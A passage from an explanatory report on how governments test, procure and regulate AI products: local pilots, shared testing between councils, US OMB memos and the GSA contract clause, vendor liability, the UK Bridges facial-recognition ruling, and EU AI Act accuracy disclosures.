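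Vendors may refuse access before the buyer signs, as they did in the US cities described earlier. Maven dealt with this by paying for a small contract first. Agencies can also use USAi to try leading models before buying them through the ordinary federal marketplace, though this doesn't help with a vendor's specialised product. A city with no money for a trial can bring 30 of its own cases to the sales demonstration and ask the vendor to run them during it. The vendor may decline, and whether the city can insist depends on its solicitation and contract. But a refusal is still informative, because running 30 cases takes the vendor almost no effort.

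Another objection is that enthusiasts run the pilots. The person who proposed the software often organises the trial, picks keen colleagues and writes the report. Choosing participants by lot stops the organiser from picking them. The pass mark reduces some of the remaining bias, provided that somebody other than the organiser sets it and marks the answers without knowing which came from the software.

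Staff may also behave differently when they know they are part of a test. A call handler might check every answer carefully during the pilot month but accept them without checking a few months later, so the trial would make the software and staff together look safer than they are. One remedy is to run the software silently at first, so that it sorts live requests without anyone seeing its answers, and the council later compares them with what staff decided. This measures only the software, so the council still has to find out how carefully people check it. Six months after launch, it could add a few requests with known wrong answers, without telling staff, and count how many of those answers staff correct.

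Nobody seems to have studied whether governments that test AI on their own cases end up with better systems than similar governments that don't. The argument for local testing rests on individual examples and on the fairly strong reasoning that results on cases similar to the buyer's are a better guide to how a system will perform than results on different ones. Local testing also can't help an official whose superiors have already decided to buy.

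### Sharing tests between small governments

A town with 300 repair requests a year can't collect 200 emergencies. It could work with other towns by sending cases to a common test centre or sharing results.

NIST launched a test centre of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), an organisation submits a private dataset and a task, and NIST measures leading models on it and gives the organisation the results. Developers never see the test data, so they can't train on it. NIST will publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty, which most benchmarks lack.

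The centre opened with three tests and results from a single model. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks but gives no dates. In the early phases it will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add, so a group of towns with a well-organised set of 2,000 repair requests would have a better chance of having its data chosen than one town with a folder of emails. The road map covers AI models and doesn't mention finished products, so a town would still need to test the vendor's software.

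The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund independent testers. It argues that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by outsiders they chose. A small council has the same problem with accuracy claims, and it has even less money to hire its own tester.

Agencies can share results without a new institution. OMB has told federal agencies to use an online collection, maintained by GSA, to share what they learn about buying AI. GAO found that four agencies were not recording their lessons, and none of the four had a policy requiring it. All four agreed to change this, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. Officials at every agency said they had worked out how to buy AI on their own and would have liked to learn from others.

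Pooled results can hide local failures. Suppose ten councils each test the same software on 200 requests and find 100 errors in total. The overall error rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. But nine of the councils might have had 8 errors each (4%) and the tenth 28 (14%), perhaps because many of its tenants write in a language the software handles badly. Performance also varied by site when Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model in nine hospitals of one US network. The AUC ranged from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.73.

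Councils that pool their tests should publish the average and each council's own result, with a description of that council's residents and cases. A council that joins later can find the most similar one, then test about 50 of its own cases. An error rate of 4% would mean about 2 errors in those 50 cases, and a rate of 14% would mean about 7.

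## What can laws and contracts make vendors show?

A council needs access to a product to test it on 200 old repair requests, and it can't read an error rate unless somebody supplies one. When vendors refuse to provide access or error rates, a government can require them to disclose what they know, secure a right to test the product, or penalize them for false claims. Each measure prevents only some misreadings.

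| Lever | Misreading it can prevent | Misreading it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Taking a score at face value because the test conditions are missing | Assuming that a well-documented score applies to the buyer's own cases |
| Right to test | Assuming that a product will work here because it worked elsewhere | Reading too much into a small or badly planned test |
| Liability for false claims | Believing a figure that the vendor invented or can't support | Misunderstanding a true figure, such as 96% accuracy for a scanner whose alarms are nearly all false |

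### What US agencies have to ask for

Two OMB memos cover federal purchases. The first, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), usually called M-25-22, gave agencies 270 days to update their purchasing policies. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, the memo also directs agencies to include terms on performance validation and pre-award testing in solicitations and contracts. Agencies must decide at the outset whether a purchase involves "high-impact" AI, roughly meaning AI used as the main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety.

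M-25-22 sets no minimum number of test cases and no pass mark. OMB recommends testing on data the vendor can't see but doesn't require it. An agency could therefore include a term on testing, let the vendor choose the cases, and learn very little. A companion memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they start using it, but that may be after they have signed the contract.

The second memo, M-26-04, covers large language models. OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to request four things from vendors:

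- an acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

The memo carries out an executive order against "woke AI", so its criteria for a good model are truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The model card an official receives probably won't show how often a chatbot gets benefit rules wrong. Agencies may, but don't have to, ask for more, including bias tests and the methods used, as well as accuracy scores on ambiguous questions. If a product uses another company's model, they can also ask what the vendor has changed, such as the standing instructions or filters, to learn how the product differs from the model on the card.

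Even the four required items don't automatically affect which vendor wins. Vought notes that agencies may use the documents to compare offers if the solicitation includes a relevant evaluation factor. An agency that doesn't know how to write such a factor, like the Veterans Affairs team that struggled with its criteria, may collect the cards but score the offers on something else.

Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists M-26-04 as in force until 11 December 2027, when it lapses unless OMB extends it. M-26-04 covers any language model an agency procures, except those in national security systems and those available under a free, open-source licence. Departments may apply it more narrowly. The Department of Energy (2026) applies its version to purchases in which AI is "a predominant function", which seems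 to exclude ordinary software with a chatbot added.

### The GSA clause

GSA went further at the end of September 2026 with a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. Most of the clause protects government data, but it also gives agencies the right to test AI and be told about changes. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which let it change its contract terms before completing a formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and that it took full effect on 19 October. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

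Under the clause, the government may run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that this right covers the system as the agency has deployed and configured it. The contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools for these assessments.

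Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* describes an earlier draft, from June, that let the government test the AI without warning the vendor or disclosing its benchmarks beforehand. But the right to test begins only once there is a contract, so it can't help an official choose between offers. The agency also still needs its own test cases with known right answers.

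#### Seven days' notice of what?

A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days if a material change reduces the model's performance or truthfulness, increases its bias or weakens its safeguards. As Zava notes, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so staff may use the worse version for months before the notice arrives.

The contractor may also never identify a drop in performance on the agency's own work. Suppose a new version raises a vendor's benchmark score from 90% to 93% but doubles the error rate on an agency's letters from 5% to 10%. The vendor sees an improvement and has no problem to report. If the agency checks 200 letters before the change and another 200 after it, it can expect about 10 errors and then about 20. A gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time even if the error rate had not changed, so the agency would have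 reasonable but not conclusive evidence. Testing both versions on the same letters would make the comparison more precise.

The clause makes that comparison easier. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 days if it is minor. An agency that already has its test cases can run a 200-case test in that time. When another company controls the model, the contractor only has to tell the agency about the change within five business days and do its best to provide the replacement.

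#### "Reasonable efforts" to be right

The contractor must also use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and express uncertainty. A contractor whose chatbot gets 8% of benefit questions wrong hasn't broken this clause if it made reasonable efforts to prevent the mistakes. An official who reads the clause as a guarantee of accuracy would be misreading it, much as other officials misread test results. The government can still suspend use of the model at any time, without first proving that the contractor made too little effort.

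#### What industry objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the draft entirely. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational and contrary to established procurement law" to hold a platform vendor responsible for everything those models do. A contractors' association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, argued that its members can answer only for what they control and can't guarantee a model's neutrality.

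This objection is persuasive about how a developer trained a model, which a reseller can't see or change. It is much weaker about test results, because a vendor can test its own product, just as a carmaker that buys its brakes from a supplier can still measure how quickly the car stops.

Vendors also worry about giving away trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft exempted trade secrets from the duty to provide documentation. Some exemption is fair, but a vendor could try to claim that an error rate is a trade secret, just as the vendor dealing with Rebecca's city called its performance figures "proprietary." Companies also warned that they might sell to the government through other routes, or not at all. If the vendors with the best products left, agencies would know more about the products they could still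 buy, but those products would be worse.

GSA accepted some of these points. It removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and softened the duty to vet subcontractors. It also set a cap of 25% of the order's value on the decommissioning costs a contractor can owe after a termination for cause.

*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) describes a different concern among critics outside the industry. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Two officials could give the same chatbot answer opposite marks on that criterion, and training in statistics wouldn't help them decide who was right. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts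 did.

### When a claim turns out to be false

Disclosure and testing depend on officials looking at evidence, but liability can work even when they don't, because a vendor that expects to pay for a false figure has a reason not to give one. The vendor also knows far more about the product than the official does, so it can often check the claim more cheaply.

A buyer can make the vendor liable for a claim by copying it into the contract as a warranty, a promise with consequences if it proves untrue. A warranty can cover even an honest mistake. In the US, the False Claims Act adds a heavier penalty if the contractor made a false statement to get paid and knew it was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or acted recklessly. The contractor can then owe the government three times its losses, if the statement was material to the payment. Vought tells agencies to identify the M-26-04 requirements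 they consider material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach.

A law or contract can hold a vendor to a claim only if the claim is specific enough to be proved false. A court could decide whether software made more than 10 errors on 200 repair requests that the council had drawn at random, but it would struggle to decide whether a chatbot is "world-leading" or has "high accuracy". Strict liability for specific claims may therefore push vendors towards vague ones, unless the solicitation also requires a number.

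Vendors can also be held liable too late. The US Federal Trade Commission's action against Evolv came more than two years after the Utica stabbing and gave Utica's schools no right to cancel. A vendor also usually isn't liable when a customer misunderstands a true statement. If the contract defines performance badly, as New York's did by counting every ShotSpotter alert as a real shooting, the vendor can meet the target honestly and the city can still misjudge the product.

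### A duty to check in Britain

A law can also make the buyer responsible for checking a product. South Wales Police used NEC's NeoFace Watch software to compare people's faces in public places with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face the cameras had probably scanned, challenged this in court. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on several grounds, including that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

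NEC had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, although one of its employees testified that the data included a wide range of faces. The judges thought the secrecy might be understandable but held that it didn't excuse the police, because British public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality and can't pass it to a supplier. The police also argued that an officer reviewed every match. The judges replied that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying faces.

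The police did have some figures, and these show how easy it would have been to draw the wrong conclusion from them:

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 34% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 18% |

An alert about a woman was much more likely to be wrong than one about a man. But there were 84 false alerts about women and 124 about men, so if the cameras scanned equal numbers of each, a woman passing by was less likely to set one off. Nobody could work out the real rates, because the system almost immediately deleted the data of people who didn't match, and the force had no count of them by sex or race. The court found that the police had never properly checked the software for bias, but it did not find that the software was biased.

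The police could have checked NEC's facial recognition software for bias without its training data. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police by having volunteers with known identities walk past the cameras. At the setting the laboratory recommended, with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, there was about one false alert for every 6,000 people who passed, and no statistically significant difference by sex or ethnicity. At lower settings, false alerts were more common for Black people. An official therefore needs to know which setting a result came from.

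Since the Bridges ruling, a public body can no longer treat a vendor's silence or general assurances as evidence that a system is fair. The ruling doesn't cover accuracy in general, so software that is wrong equally often about everyone could satisfy the equality duty and still be useless. A resident also has to be willing to sue, and Bridges didn't win until three years after the scans began.

#### The transparency standard

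The UK government also publishes information about its own systems under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which a public body describes what an algorithmic tool does, who supplied it, what data it uses and how well it performs. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024 and later extended it to some of the agencies they oversee. It is optional for councils and police forces. The standard covers tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people.

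Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. Departments have added more since, but the register still doesn't list all the AI they use. The requirement is government policy rather than law, so a resident can't go to court simply because a record is missing.

A good record would help the next buyer most. A council considering the same product could see that a department already uses it and ask that department for its error rate. But the department writes the record after choosing the product, too late to help with its own purchase. The answer on performance is also free text, so it can be as vague as the answers on voluntary fact sheets, and it can't include an error rate the department never obtained.

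### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the company that provides a system, regardless of the contract. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used to decide on welfare benefits, assess students or support police work. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that a buyer can understand. These must state the system's accuracy and the measure used, what could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

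This would fill many of the gaps in the documents that vendors supply now. A vendor of welfare software could no longer just write "high accuracy". However, the law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a number, and it doesn't require a test on the buyer's own cases. A vendor could report a flattering accuracy figure and describe its method correctly, even if the welfare office's claimants differ from the people in the vendor's test.

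These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 move the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as welfare and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. High-risk systems that public authorities bought before those dates must comply by August 2030. A benefits office that buys a system today can't yet rely on Article 13, so it has to ask for the same information in the contract. Many ordinary purchases, such as a chatbot that explains opening hours or an assistant that drafts emails, will not count as high-risk.

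Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty to give companies that build on their models documentation describing the models' abilities and limits. This weakens one excuse that vendors give on fact sheets, but vendors don't have to pass all of the documentation on to the city.

#### Clauses a buyer can copy

European public buyers can use a voluntary set of model contract clauses, which procurement specialists prepared with the European Commission's support and updated in March 2025. One version follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a lighter version is for other AI. The clauses cover documentation, accuracy, human oversight and the buyer's right to audit the vendor.

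The clauses save a small town from drafting legal terms, which helps because its lawyer may see one AI contract a year. But the buyer and vendor still have to specify the required accuracy and how to measure it, and a town that couldn't judge an R-squared value will find that just as hard. The clauses also leave payment and liability to the main contract, so the town has to decide separately what happens if the vendor misses the agreed accuracy.

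### Certificates and pass marks

Officials in the US city interviews wanted something simpler, either an outside body to certify products or clear guidance on how accurate a product should be. The request is reasonable, because it makes little sense for 500 towns to each investigate the same chatbot. A certificate would also help officials who lack power, because "it isn't certified" is easier to defend in a meeting than a worry about confidence intervals.

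A fixed pass mark is a problem because the right one depends on the task, the base rate and the consequences of each kind of mistake. For example, a rule that software must be at least 95% accurate would reject the fraud system described earlier, which catches 90% of frauds but classifies only 94.9% of claims correctly. The same rule would accept software that never flags anybody, because it classifies about 98% of claims correctly.

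Separate limits for missed frauds and false alarms would fix that absurdity, but the same limits wouldn't suit every office. An office with two investigators can't handle as many false alarms as one with 20. A pass mark based on current practice, such as "misses no more emergencies than staff do now", adapts better to local conditions, but each buyer then has to measure its current practice.

Certificates can also go out of date because AI products change. By Zava's count, Anthropic gave software developers 61 days' notice before retiring a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2026. A certificate for a chatbot built on that version would then have described a product that no longer existed in that form. The certifier could retest every version, but large vendors can afford this more easily than small ones. If retesting is slow, agencies may also be stuck with an older, worse model because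 the newer one isn't certified yet.

Officials can easily misunderstand what a certificate covers. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, an auditor can certify that a company has suitable procedures. The certificate doesn't show how often the company's products are wrong. In the EU, high-risk AI systems will carry the CE mark, but for most of the uses the law lists as high-risk, the provider will check its own compliance. The mark therefore doesn't prove that an independent laboratory measured the system's accuracy.

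Certifying the measurement instead of the product would avoid some of this. An independent body would run a standard test, publish the error rates with the test date and the version tested, and leave the decision to the buyer. Fuel-economy labels for cars work in much the same way. Vendors could no longer choose test cases that flatter their products. Officials would still have to judge whether the standard cases resemble local ones, and no such tests exist yet for most public services.

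### Purchases that no clause reaches

Buyers can use these terms only if they can add them to a contract, so the terms don't cover free tools or small purchases made on the vendor's own terms. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the GSA clause overrides conflicting click-through terms only where it applies. It doesn't apply to a city's subscription, or to a federal purchase if the government doesn't require the AI function, open it or use it to process government data.

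GAO found that agencies developed some of their more advanced AI through agreements outside the federal acquisition regulations. Those agreements give officials more freedom to negotiate test terms, but don't automatically include the standard clauses. M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with built-in AI, such as word processors.

Duties that attach to the public body or the product cover more cases because they don't depend on the price. A British police force that gets face recognition as a gift has the same duty to check it for bias as one that pays millions, and the EU's accuracy disclosures will apply to cheap high-risk systems as well as expensive ones. For these duties to help, somebody in the organisation still has to know that the tool is in use.
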